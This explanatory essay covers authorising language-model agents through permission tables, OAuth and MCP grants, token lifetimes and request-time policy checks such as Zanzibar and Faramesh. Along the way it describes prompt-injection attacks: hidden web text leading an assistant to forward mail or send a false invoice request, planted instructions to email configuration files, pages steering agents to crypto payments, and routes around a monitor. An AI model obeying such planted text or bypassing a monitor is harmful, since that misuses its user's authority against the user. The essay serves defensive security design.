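# Authorising software agents: permissions granted in advance, checks at each request, and access policies written as logic rules

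## What it means to authorise an agent

In computer security, authorisation means deciding who may do what to which resource. The problem dates from the time-sharing computers of the 1960s, where several people used one machine and each needed protection from the others' mistakes and malice. File permissions on a laptop and roles in a company database are common solutions.

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal a user sets. Most recent agents run on a language model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which the user states a task in ordinary language and the model works on it by calling tools in a loop. A tool is an outside function, such as one that fetches a web page, and a tool call is one request to that function with its arguments filled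 in.

Suppose Ana asks her assistant agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to her manager, Ben, whose address she supplies. The run goes like this:

1. The agent calls read_page(url) with the address of the page. The tool returns the page's text, which joins Ana's request in the material the model works from.
2. The model writes a summary. It calls no tool here, so no outside service has anything to allow or refuse.
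3. The agent calls send_email(recipient, body), with Ben's address as the recipient and the summary as the body. A message leaves in Ana's name.
4. The tool returns a confirmation, and the agent tells Ana that it has finished.

The send_email call needs a guard because the model filled in both arguments and Ana will be held responsible for the result. The read_page call hardly needs one if the page is public.

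### The access matrix

The usual way to write down permissions comes from *Protection* (Lampson, 1971). A principal is a person, program or organisation that can receive permissions and in whose name requests arrive. (Lampson's word is "domain", a context in which a process has certain powers.) A resource is a thing that needs protecting, and an operation is something a principal might do to it, such as read or delete. A permission allows a particular principal to perform a particular operation on a particular resource.

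Lampson arranges the permissions in a table *A* with one row per principal and one column per resource. The cell *A*[*p*, *r*] holds the set of operations that principal *p* may perform on resource *r*. A request is then a triple (*p*, *o*, *r*), and the system allows it exactly when *o* is a member of *A*[*p*, *r*]. For Ana's task the table might look like this:

| | Web page | Ana's stored mail | Ana's sending account |
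|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | read | owner, read, delete | owner, send |
| **Assistant agent** | read | – | send |
| **Ben** | read | – | – |

Both of the agent's calls pass because its cell for the web page contains "read" and its cell for the sending account contains "send". A request to read Ana's stored mail fails because that cell is empty. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) recommend this treatment of empty cells, which they call fail-safe defaults. They argue that a mistake in a system that requires explicit permission tends to block somebody, who complains, whereas a mistake in a system that lists only what to forbid tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

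Lampson also gave rules for changing the table. The owner of a resource can add operations to anyone's cell in that column, which is how "send" got into the agent's row. Each entry also has a copy flag, and a principal can pass an operation on to others only if the flag is set in its own entry. Ana can therefore let the agent send mail without letting it pass that permission to programs it starts. Lampson wanted the flag for a similar situation, in which a half-tested program could otherwise give away access that its user had lent it.

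A realistic table has a great many rows and columns and is mostly empty, so systems store slices of it. Cutting by row gives each principal a list of what it may use. The agent's list is:

- web page: read
- Ana's sending account: send

Lampson calls each entry in such a list a capability, and the whole a capability list. (His text actually speaks of attaching a domain's "column" to it, a slip, since his own rows carry the domain names.) Cutting by column gives each resource a list of who may use it, an access control list. For Ana's sending account that list is:

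- Ana: owner, send
- assistant agent: send

The rows and columns hold the same information, but they make different checks easy. The agent's row shows everything the agent can touch, while the column for Ana's mail shows everyone who can send mail in her name. A capability works like a ticket, so nobody must be able to forge one. An access control list names who is allowed access, so it is useless unless the system can tell who is making the request.

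### Who is asking, and whether they may

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that principal may have what it asks for. Lampson illustrates authentication with an idealised system in which programs communicate only by messages. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The system puts the sender's number at the front, and the sender cannot change it. Knowing that number doesn't help anyone else impersonate program 6389, so unlike a password, it need not be secret.

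This step is easy to get wrong with agents. If Ana gives the agent her own password, the mail service will authenticate every request as Ana's and check her row of the table instead of the narrower row she meant for the agent. The agent can then read and delete her stored mail. Standards for giving agents their own identities are still unsettled. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes a 2026 draft in which the US standards institute NIST asks industry and government how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents.

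A table of permissions protects data only if some component checks requests against it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, called that component the reference monitor. It checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of authorised references. Anderson required that nobody can tamper with the mechanism, that no request bypasses it, and that it is small enough to analyse and test completely. He then applied these conditions to the HIS 635, a commercial machine of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check turned off when working on the program's behalf, so the mechanism failed the second condition. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor failed the third, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions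 were too many to analyse and test completely.

Saltzer and Schroeder use the term complete mediation for the condition that no request can bypass the permission check. They conclude that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which is why authorisation depends on authentication. They also conclude that designers should be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses an earlier approval, because the permission may have changed since.

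The natural place for a monitor in Ana's agent is between the model and its tools, where it can inspect each call to send_email with both arguments filled in and allow or block it. It is easy to overlook ways around the monitor. If the agent can also run commands on Ana's laptop, and a mail program there is already logged in, the agent can send a message without calling send_email. A model trained to refuse bad requests is also not a monitor in Anderson's sense. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a check which correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time still leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit, and that nobody can currently prove that a language model will always enforce a policy.

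The agent's row should, by the standard principle of least privilege, contain only the permissions the agent needs. In Saltzer and Schroeder's wording, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or an error, and it leaves fewer programs to examine after someone has misused a permission. *Least-privilege access* (Rijo, 2026) quotes NIST's current definition, which explicitly covers "processes acting on behalf of users" and so includes agents. Permissions are broader than this in practice. Rijo also cites a Microsoft finding that people and programs use under 5% of the cloud permissions they hold.

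The table above violates least privilege too. Ana's job requires one message to Ben with a summary of one page, but the "send" entry allows any message to anyone.

### Why an agent is harder to authorise than an ordinary program

The developer of an ordinary application knows what it is for. On Android phones, as Christodorescu and colleagues describe, the developer picks from a fixed set of permissions and presents the choice to the user at installation, and a sceptic can check the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has a general-purpose model and an instruction from the user. Their example is a browser agent working in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The user asks it to comment on issue 745, saying that the job is done. Least privilege for that task means permission to open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and nothing else on the site. Nobody could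 have written that list before the user gave the instruction, and the list has to change again if the user then asks for a summary of the issue.

Computers have always run programs whose behaviour nobody knew in advance, and Anderson designed the reference monitor for that case, with a malicious user running arbitrary code on a shared machine. The monitor could treat the program as hostile because it already had a list of what the user was entitled to do. But Ana's entitlements are far too broad a limit for an agent, since she may email whomever she likes. The agent should be limited to what she wants done on this occasion, and the only record of that is a short and usually incomplete request.

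The other difficulty is that the text an agent reads can change what it does next. Often this is what the user wants. An agent summarising a GitLab issue may find that it depends on a second issue and sensibly decide to read both. But *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes a language model's input as one undifferentiated sequence of tokens, the fragments of text the model processes, and nothing in it marks which part carries authority. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text in a document or web page, and the model follows it as an instruction.

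Suppose the page that Ana wants summarised contains a line in white type on a white background, telling any AI assistant to forward the newest message in the user's mailbox to an outside address. To obey, the agent must first read Ana's stored mail, which the table does not allow. If the hidden line instead tells the assistant to email Ben that Ana needs him to approve an invoice today, the agent needs only the "send" permission, which it has. Authentication succeeds because the request comes from Ana's agent. Authorisation also succeeds, and Ben is the recipient Ana named. The agent has become a confused deputy, a program that holds one party's authority and is led to use it for another.

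Hidden text of this sort reaches models easily. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, published a fake council page about bin collections containing six hidden instructions for AI assistants, including one to email his configuration files to an outside address. The software that converted the page into text for the model dropped the two instructions he had put in an HTML comment and an image's description. The model received the other four in the same form as the collection days. Criminals also use the technique. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

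### AgentDojo, a common test

Much of the evidence on defences comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four workplaces (office tools with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) and gives an agent 97 legitimate tasks, such as paying a bill from a file or finding someone's address on her website and inviting her to Slack. It also includes 27 attacker goals, such as sending a security code to the attacker. Pairing each task with each goal in the same workplace gives 629 test cases. In each case the attacker's text sits inside something a tool returns, such as an email or a web page, and the standard version is written as if it were a note from the user asking the agent to do the attacker's errand first. Ordinary program code then checks the final state of the mailbox or bank account, rather than a language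 model, because the planted text might fool the model too. The two main measures are utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, with or without an attack present, and attack success rate, which is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is reached.

Results from different years should be compared with care. The version that *SecOPD* (2026) used has 949 pairs, and all of the growth is in the office suite, which went from 240 to 560. The tasks are also short, averaging three steps according to *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduces a harder benchmark. The standard attack is also somewhat less effective against newer models. In *AutoDojo* (2026) it succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence, so a low score may reflect an outdated attack more than a good defence. Adding the PIGuard defence cut the standard attack's success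 rate to zero but also lowered the model's utility without an attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. AutoDojo's automatically generated attacks still succeeded with PIGuard in place, in 8.2% of cases overall and 13.2% in the bank suite, which is more than the standard attack achieved with no defence.

AutoDojo's results suggest that attacks succeed most often when the user's request specifies least about what the agent should be allowed to do. On the bank tasks, with the older model Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, generated attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases where the user left the choice of action open, and in 13.9% where the request was fully specified. The groups are small and the numbers noisy, but the same ordering largely held in the other suites.

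### Two questions

The decision to allow a call such as send_email(recipient, body) can be made before the agent starts or when it makes the call. Ana or her employer can fix the agent's permissions in advance, before anyone knows the recipient or the body. They often do this with an access token, a piece of data that a service accepts as proof of certain permissions. Named bundles of these permissions are called scopes. Alternatively, the service can decide when it receives the call, based on who is asking and on whose behalf. It can then also consider the recipient and the body, but only if somebody has supplied a rule for judging them.

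A cell in Lampson's table holds a bare word such as "send", but a permission such as "send, but only to Ben, and only a summary of the page Ana named" contains conditions. Someone has to write these conditions in a form that a machine can apply and a person can check. The options include tick-boxes on a settings page, ordinary program code, and logic languages such as Datalog, in which a policy consists of facts and if-then rules.

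## Permissions granted before the agent starts

An advance grant is a permission that someone gives before the agent makes any request that uses it. In terms of Lampson's table, a grant made at time *t*₀ names a principal *p*, a set *G* of operation-and-resource pairs, and usually an expiry time *e*. When *p* asks at time *t* to perform operation *o* on resource *r*, the reference monitor allows it exactly when (*o*, *r*) is in *G* and *t*₀ ≤ *t* < *e*. The monitor still inspects every request, but it only looks up a decision already made. If Ana gives her assistant "send" permission at nine o'clock, valid until ten, her mail service accepts every send request the assistant makes in that hour, regardless of what the assistant has read since nine or whom the message is for.

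Permissions granted in advance take several forms, which people often confuse. One is a capability, which lets its holder use one resource. Whether a program should be able to name resources it has no right to use is an old dispute that bears on confused deputies. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for long-lived agents in which capabilities can also carry conditions, an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. A capability for Ana's errand could be limited to one message.

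The common form of access token also works for whoever holds it. But its scopes usually specify only a kind of access, such as sending mail. The message and its recipient are in the request, separate from the token.

An allowlist of tools is coarser still. Ana's would allow read_page and send_email with any arguments. AgentDojo includes a defence of this type. An allowlist grants permission only if the component that runs the tools blocks all others. Zhang warns against treating a tool's description in the model's input as permission to use the tool, because the description only affects which tool calls the model generates.

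A configuration file can hold any of these, and its effect depends on the program that reads it. In Agent libOS, one file sets a ceiling on what a process may do. A process may act only where both the ceiling and its capabilities allow it, so a high ceiling alone grants no permissions. Another file has a field for "required capabilities", which also grants none. If a required capability is missing, the runtime records this and starts the agent anyway.

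### An OAuth grant, step by step

OAuth is the usual way for one application to get limited access to a person's account with another. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the September draft of OAuth's next version, describes the problems with the earlier practice, in which users gave the application their password. The application had to store the password and could do everything the user could. The user could shut it out only by changing the password, which also shut out every other application that used it.

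OAuth has four roles. Ana is the resource owner, the assistant's program is the client, and the mail service is the resource server. An authorisation server, which the mail company may run itself, checks who Ana is and issues tokens.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision, builds on OAuth 2.1. If Ana's mail tool sits behind an MCP server, the grant goes like this:

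1. **Request without a token.** The assistant's program calls the mail server. The server refuses with error 401 and should name the scope it needs, say "mail:send". It also points to a file that identifies its authorisation server.
2. **Authorisation request.** The program makes up a secret value and opens Ana's browser at the authorisation server. It passes along its own identifier, the scope, the address of the mail server and a hash of the secret.
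3. **Consent.** Ana logs in to the authorisation server, so the assistant never sees her password. The server should show her which program is asking, for what scope and for how long. She agrees.
4. **Code and token.** The authorisation server sends the browser back to the assistant with a temporary code, which should last ten minutes at most. The program exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token. A thief who copied only the code could not do this.
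5. **Use.** The program attaches the token to every request. The mail server checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, that the authorisation server issued it for this mail server, and that its scope covers the request.

The program around the language model holds the token, and the model takes no part in authorisation. The program should keep the token out of the model's input, because anyone who obtains an ordinary token can use it.

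How narrow the grant is depends largely on the first step. If the server names no scope, the client should ask for every scope on the server's published list. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), that list is meant to be the minimum for basic use, but the server's operators write it, and if they include too many scopes, every client that relies on it will ask for too much. Authorisation is also optional in MCP. A tool server that runs on Ana's own machine and communicates with the agent through standard input and output should take its credentials from the environment instead, so she may never see a consent screen for it.

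### What a scope permits beyond the task

Of Google's general scopes for Gmail, gmail.send fits Ana's errand best. Google describes it as "Send email on your behalf," and it doesn't limit the recipient, the number of messages or their content. The gmail.compose scope would also let the assistant manage her drafts, and the broadest scope would let it read all her mail and delete it permanently. Google advises developers to request the broadest scope only if their application must delete mail without going through the trash.

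A few scopes for add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail, depend on what the user is doing. One of them allows an add-on to manage drafts and send mail when the user interacts with the add-on. That would stop an add-on from sending mail overnight, but it still doesn't restrict who can receive the mail.

Suppose Ana also wants the assistant to find half an hour when she and Ben are both free. Google's *CalendarScopes* lists a scope for seeing availability only, which is enough for this task. Broader scopes allow the assistant to change events on the calendars she owns, or on all her calendars. According to Google's *Class CalendarService.ScopeConstants*, the full scope also allows it to share calendars and permanently delete them.

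Scopes can fit well when a task needs a whole kind of access and no more, as the calendar errand does. They fit the mail errand badly because Ana wants to limit an argument of the call.

### Requests with amounts and names in them

In the standard *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell argue that scopes can express read access to a profile but not a transfer of 45 euros to Merchant A. They add a parameter, authorization_details, that holds a list of structured objects. Each object has a type, which determines what other fields it may contain. Their payment example gives the amount, the currency, and the payee's name and account number. The user can see these details before agreeing, and the authorisation server and the payment service enforce them together.

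A request for Ana's errand might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "email_message",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipient": "ben@example.com",
  "max_messages": 1
}
```

The type and the last two fields are made up for this example. RFC 9396 lets each service define its own types and fields, so a mail service would have to define these, show them to Ana in words she understands, and count the messages. The authorisation server must reject any type or field it doesn't recognise, so a misspelt limit produces an error instead of a token without the limit.

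The user can also fill in part of the request. In one of the standard's examples, an application requests access to bank accounts but leaves the list of accounts empty, and the user picks them on the consent screen. Ana's assistant could likewise leave the recipient empty and let Ana choose Ben from her contacts, so the model would have no influence over who may receive the message.

Someone still has to write the objects correctly. An object grants every combination of the values in its fields, so one that lists "read" and "write" next to "contacts" and "photos" grants all four combinations. An application that only needs to read contacts and write photos must send two objects. There is also no standard way to tell whether one request covers more access than another. "Write" includes "read" in some services but not in others, so each type needs its own comparison rule.

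Support for RFC 9396 is also incomplete. Zehavi's draft proposal, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), points out that the RFC gives a client no way to discover how a service describes its types. MCP's July revision doesn't include RFC 9396 among the standards it builds on, and its instructions to clients are about scopes.

The object above would stop the assistant from writing to a stranger or writing to Ben twice. It would not stop the assistant from following the hidden line that tells it to email Ben about an invoice, since that is one message to Ben. Nobody can specify the summary's text in advance, because it hasn't been written yet.

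### The case for granting in advance

The argument for advance grants rests on three premises, and each holds only under certain conditions.

One advantage of granting permissions in advance is that the user sees the whole list once. This matters more with agents than with ordinary software, because if Ana agrees before the agent reads anything, no web page can have influenced what the agent asked for. RFC 9396 helps by requiring the authorisation server to show scopes and structured details together. But the user may still misunderstand the list. "Send email on your behalf" is short and accurate, yet a person who has just asked for one email to her manager may well read it as permission for that email only. Hardt and colleagues leave it to the user to review the request and decide.

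Another premise is that the mail service can act without contacting another server. In older designs, as Hardt and colleagues explain, each service evaluated the policy for every call. Each service therefore needed an up-to-date copy of the policies or had to contact a central server each time. With OAuth, the authorisation server evaluates the policies only when it creates a token. For an agent that makes one call every two seconds, a one-hour token replaces 1,800 policy decisions with one. The mail service can also keep working for a while if the authorisation server goes down. The mail service can work independently like this only if the token carries its permissions inside it under a signature. Some tokens are just reference numbers, which the mail service must look up with the authorisation server.

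An agent can't use permissions it was never given, and this premise matters most for security. As long as the agent can't bypass the monitor, the premise holds however badly the model behaves, even if it follows the hidden line about forwarding Ana's newest message.

Zhang builds a runtime on this premise. An agent may write new tools for itself or start child processes, but doing so gives it no more authority over existing files or accounts. In tests, the runtime completed all 33 tasks, with 0 out of 119 for both unauthorised effects and wrongful refusals. This is good evidence that a runtime can enforce the grants it has, but not that people would choose grants narrow enough to be worth enforcing. Zhang doesn't claim that the runtime eliminates prompt injection.

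### People grant too much

One objection to granting permissions in advance is that nobody can list everything an agent will need, so people grant broad access to avoid interruptions. Christodorescu and colleagues see a conflict here, because more access makes an agent better at its task, but the principle of least privilege requires giving it less.

Microsoft has measured over-granting in cloud computing, where companies rent servers and storage and assign permissions to staff and programs. The figure of under 5% that Rijo cites appears to come from Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*. The report drew on risk assessments at more than 150 organisations and found that over 90% of identities, meaning user accounts and the accounts that programs run under, used less than 5% of their permissions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of Cloud Permissions Are Actively Used* reports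 a Microsoft figure of 1% for 2023. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report*, which uses 2023 data and covers 209 million identities, found that 2% of 51,000 permissions were used and rated half of the 51,000 as high-risk.

The figures of 5%, 1% and 2% don't form a trend, because the 2021 figure describes how many identities fall below a threshold, while the later ones give a share of permissions. The 51,000 is probably a count of different permissions, not of individual grants. The 2024 report describes this as a 22% increase, which implies about 42,000 the year before, and Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* from that time refers to over 40,000 permissions that "can be granted". Microsoft sold a product for managing permissions, and the 2024 figures come from its customers. None of the figures is about language-model agents.

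The gap is still far too large for these caveats to explain. Microsoft also found that more than half of cloud identities had access to all permissions and resources. It seems that people grant everything because working out the right list is tedious. The problem may be worse with agents, because their tasks vary more than a backup program's. An unused permission is also more dangerous when an agent holds it. An employee who could delete a database usually doesn't want to, but an agent can be made to try by instructions planted in the text it reads.

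An advance grant only has to come before the agent's request, so it can be written after the user has stated the task. When Ana asks for her summary, she names Ben as the recipient, so the grant can list only him. This answers the objection for tasks whose details are all in the instruction. It doesn't help when Ana asks the agent to email whoever is listed as the contact on the web page, because an attacker could have put that contact there. To finish this task, the agent would need an advance grant that covers any recipient.

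### Permissions that outlive their cancellation

Circumstances can also change after the grant. Ana may see the assistant doing something odd and cancel its access, or she may leave the company. A mail service that checks only the token will keep accepting it until it expires, which is the kind of reused approval that Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of.

The usual reply is to make tokens short-lived, as Hardt and colleagues recommend. The example in their draft uses a lifetime of one hour, but the draft sets no particular lifetime.

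Suppose a token lasts *L* minutes, and Ana cancels at a moment that is equally likely to fall anywhere in that time. The time left is then anything from 0 to *L*, with an average of *L*/2. For a 60-minute token that is 30 minutes. An agent that makes a call every two seconds makes 30 a minute, so on average 900 calls go through after Ana has cancelled, and 1,800 if she cancels just after the token was issued. Shorter lives reduce this in proportion:

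| Token life | Average time usable after cancellation | Calls in that time | Tokens needed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 900 | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 225 | 4 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 75 | 12 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 15 | 60 |

Ana doesn't have to approve each new access token. The client can hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it sends only to the authorisation server in exchange for new access tokens. When Ana cancels, the authorisation server stops accepting the refresh token, so the client can't get another access token after the current one. If the server kept accepting it, the client could keep renewing its access, however short-lived each access token was.

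The table also shows that halving the exposure by shortening a token's life doubles the number of renewals. If tokens last two seconds, the client needs a new one for every call, and the authorisation server is back to making 1,800 decisions an hour. Reference tokens have much the same effect. The mail service checks the token with the authorisation server on each request, so it detects a cancellation at once, but it can no longer handle requests without that server.

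A few minutes' exposure may be acceptable for an agent that makes many requests and mostly reads files, but less so for email, because one message to the wrong person can do the damage and nobody can take it back. A limit on the number of uses protects email better, because a grant for a single message allows at most one call after cancellation, however long the grant lasts. Short token lifetimes also do little about changes that nobody reports to the authorisation server. If Ben moves to a competitor and nobody updates the records, each new token will rely on the same outdated information.

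### Adding permissions during the task

The authorisation server fixes a token's contents when it issues the token, but an agent's needs can change during a task. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after MCP, describes agent tasks that run for long periods across several systems and need further privileges as new information comes in. MCP provides for this through step-up authorisation, in which further privileges are requested when they are needed.

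Suppose Ana's token covers only mail, and after reading the summary she asks the assistant to find a time to discuss it with Ben. The assistant calls the calendar tool on the same server. The server should refuse the call with error 403 and the code "insufficient_scope", and list all the scopes the operation needs in that response so that Ana doesn't face one approval screen after another. The client adds these to the scopes it has requested before, sends Ana back to the authorisation server to approve the combined set, and retries the call with the new token. The client should stop retrying after a few failures.

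This makes it reasonable to start with a small grant, which is the best practical answer to over-granting so far. But permissions accumulate, because under Model Context Protocol, clients should keep earlier scopes so that they don't lose access they still need for other operations. Nothing in the procedure removes a scope when a task is finished, so an assistant that runs all week can end up with every scope it has ever needed. OAuth lets a client use its refresh token to get a narrower access token, but the client has to choose to do so.

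Permission granted mid-task is also badly timed, because the agent may already have read the page with the hidden text. If the text leads it to try to open Ana's mailbox, the server refuses and names the missing scope. The client, which acts for a user, should then start the step-up procedure. Ana sees a genuine screen from her mail company asking whether the assistant may read her mail. She may find that strange in the middle of a summary, or she may click "allow" to get the job finished. The server's refusal would have stopped the attack by itself, but with step-up the attack fails only if Ana notices something is wrong. Christodorescu and colleagues consider clearing the agent's context and working out its permissions again whenever the task changes. They call this secure, but it makes the agent forget what it has learned so far.

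Single-use grants keep permissions from accumulating. In Agent libOS, a person can approve one exact operation, and the runtime issues a capability that works once. Zehavi proposes a compatible mechanism for OAuth, in which a service would respond to a request that a token's structured details don't cover by returning an error containing the details the client should ask for next. A mail service could return the details for sending one message to Ben, and Ana could approve exactly that. She would see the recipient and decide on that particular call a few seconds before the agent makes it.

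## Decisions made at each request from the requester's identity

In a check on request, some component decides whether to allow each call when it arrives. Just as Ana can approve one email a few seconds before the assistant sends it, a service could decide every call this way, usually without asking her. For a request *q* from principal *p* at time *t*, the decision is a function *f*(*p*, *q*, *P*, *S*), where *P* is the policy and *S* is the set of facts it refers to, both as they stand at *t*. With an advance grant, someone applied the policy at an earlier time *t*₀.

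The two arrangements lead to different decisions when something changes between *t*₀ and *t*. By the time the assistant calls send_email, the model has chosen a recipient and written a body, and Ana may have cancelled the assistant's access or left the company. A check at each request can use these facts if someone records them where it has access to them and keeps the records up to date.

### One email, step by step

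With a check on request, Ana's email to Ben goes like this:

1. The program around the model sends the call, along with proof of its own identity and the name of the user it is working for. The proof might be a signature that only this program can produce.
2. A component in front of the mail system holds the call. It checks the proof and passes the details to a decision service.
3. The decision service gathers the facts that the policy needs, such as whether Ana still works for the company and whether Ben's address belongs to a colleague.
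4. The service evaluates the policy and answers "allow" or "deny". Some systems can also answer "wait" and ask a person.
5. On "allow", the component in front of the mail system lets the call through. On "deny", or if no answer comes, it returns an error and no email leaves.

The policy decision point is the service that answers whether a call is allowed, and the policy enforcement point is the component that holds the call until the answer arrives. A company can run one decision point for all its tools, so that it can change a rule in one place, but every tool needs an enforcement point in front of it. The enforcement points must therefore meet Anderson's condition that no request bypasses the monitor. Even a perfect policy can't stop the agent from sending a message through the mail program already logged in on Ana's laptop, because that message doesn't pass through an enforcement point.

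Splitting the work also creates a risk that the call that goes through is not the one the decision point approved. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a product meant to prevent this, made by the company Fatmi works for, and follows one email through it. The example starts with three versions of a call that sends "ok" to a single address. One has its fields in a different order, and another has a stray space and an empty extra field. Faramesh converts all three to one standard form and computes a hash of it, which serves as a fingerprint. The decision point then evaluates the policy against the call and a snapshot of the system's state. In this example, the decision is to wait for a person. Replaying the same call under a stricter policy results in a denial.

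When the decision point allows a call, it signs an approval that contains the fingerprint, and the enforcement point runs only the call that matches, so an approval for one email can't be used for another. The approval also records the policy version and the state it was based on, and it becomes invalid if either changes. Whoever designs the standard form has to decide which differences between calls to ignore. Dropping a space at the end of an email is harmless, but a stray space in a command that deletes files can change which files it deletes.

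Fatmi calls the boundary "non-bypassable", but the measurements don't fully support this. The paper defines coverage as 1 minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid approval, and reports 0.9993 for normal running. Taken literally, this means 7 attempts in 10,000 executed without a valid approval. The paper attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test program introduced deliberately. Yet in a separate test, none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool got past the enforcement point. The two results are hard to reconcile, and the discrepancy matters because a reference monitor has to mediate every request.

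### What it costs to check every request

*Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) provides the best public evidence on what it takes to check every call with a central system. It describes the system that Calendar, Drive, YouTube and hundreds of other Google applications use to check permissions.

Zanzibar stores access control lists as short records of the form object#relation@user. Two records for Ana's sending account might be:

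```
account:ana#sender@group:helpers#member
group:helpers#member@assistant
```

The first line gives every member of the group "helpers" the relation "sender" to Ana's account, and the second puts the assistant in that group. A check determines whether user *U* has relation *R* to object *O*. It succeeds if a record gives *U* that relation directly, or gives it to some group *G* and the same kind of check shows that *U* is in *G*. Groups can contain groups, so one check may require a long chain of others, which Zanzibar spreads over many servers.

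At the time of the paper, Zanzibar held more than two trillion such records, with full copies in more than 30 places around the world, and ran on more than 10,000 servers. In a sample week, checks peaked at about 4.2 million a second. Even at the slowest point of that week, the median check took about 3 milliseconds, 95% finished within 11 and 99% within 20. (These figures are for checks that didn't need data from the last ten seconds. The others are slower.)

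At 3 milliseconds each, the checks on a single agent's 1,800 calls an hour add only 5.4 seconds to the hour. Slow checks matter more if the assistant searches Ana's files, because one search can need a hundred checks before it can show any results. If each check independently has a 1% chance of taking more than 20 milliseconds, the chance that at least one of a hundred does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Pang and colleagues did a good deal of engineering to reduce such delays. For example, their system also sends a slow database query to another server and uses whichever reply comes back first.

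The larger drawback is that every tool stops working when the decision point does, because a service that gets no answer has to refuse the request. Zanzibar was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years, which Pang and colleagues translate into less than two minutes of global downtime a quarter. Few companies could run their own service that reliably, so a signed token still has an advantage, because the mail service can check it by itself.

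### Withdrawing access in the right order

A check made at request time is only as current as the data it uses. Zanzibar answers most checks from a nearby copy of the access lists, which lags behind the latest version, because using the latest version would mean synchronising data across continents for each check.

Suppose Ana removes the assistant from a shared folder's access list and then asks Ben to add next year's salaries to a document in the folder. If the assistant tries to read the document, and the server handling the request has Ben's new text but a copy of the list from before Ana's change, the assistant gets the salaries. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. A delay of a few seconds in updating the list is enough to cause it, and Ana can't see that anything went wrong.

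Zanzibar prevents it with timestamps. Its database timestamps every change, and a change caused by an earlier one always gets a later timestamp. When Ben saves the salaries at time *T*c, the document service asks Zanzibar for a token, called a zookie, that encodes the current time, and stores it with the new text. The service must send the zookie with any later check on that text, and Zanzibar then uses a copy of the lists no older than *T*c. Ana removed the assistant before *T*c, so that copy includes the removal. Within that limit, Zanzibar can use whichever copy is quickest. Checks that could use data more than ten seconds old outnumbered the rest by about a hundred to one.

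By itself, the zookie protects only text added after the assistant's access is withdrawn, so the assistant might still be able to read the older text for a few seconds. This seems a sensible trade-off for documents, since the assistant could have read that text a minute earlier.

Zookies suit email less well, because a message the assistant is about to send has no earlier version with a zookie attached. For changes to content, Zanzibar has a slower check that uses the latest lists, and a mail service could treat sending as such a change. If it used ten-second-old data instead, an agent that makes a call every two seconds could get about five calls through after Ana cancelled its access, compared with 900 on average with a one-hour token.

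Much of this is now available outside Google through SpiceDB and OpenFGA, two authorisation services that describe themselves as inspired by Zanzibar, according to kt's *Google Zanzibar Deep Dive*. OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization* includes guides to treating agents as principals and to limiting an agent to a single task or session. Decision points have also started to evaluate more of the request. A Zanzibar check takes a user, a relation and an object, so it can establish whether the assistant may send from Ana's account, but it doesn't cover the message's recipient or body. Faramesh evaluates the whole call, including its arguments, and its median decision took 2.24 milliseconds with 256 policies. That test ran on one desktop-class machine with no network, so the result isn't directly comparable with Zanzibar's 3 milliseconds, but it suggests that examining arguments needn't be slow.

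### Whose identity counts

Ana's request reaches the mail service through a program, so the service could check Ana's permissions, the program's, or a combination of the two.

If Ana gives the assistant her password, the system checks only her identity, so the assistant can do whatever she can. The log will also record Ana as the sender of the assistant's message about the invoice.

If the assistant has its own identity, Ana can cancel its access separately, and the log records which program acted. This works well while the assistant belongs to her. But if her company runs one assistant for all 200 employees, the assistant's row in the access matrix must cover all 200 mail accounts. A check of that row confirms only that the company's assistant is calling, so it passes whichever employee made the request.

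The remaining choice is to put both identities, the user's and the assistant's, on the request. Pang and colleagues mention an early example, the 1990s operating system Taos. If user *U* logged in at workstation *W* and opened a file, the file server received the request as coming from "*W* for *U*". An access control list could then let a person read her own mail, but only through the mail server. Similarly, an entry for "assistant for Ana" on Ana's sending account would let the assistant send from it only when working for her. OpenFGA also distinguishes acting "on behalf of" a user from acting "as" that user, so it stores the assistant's permission to act for Ana as a separate record, which she can delete without affecting her own access.

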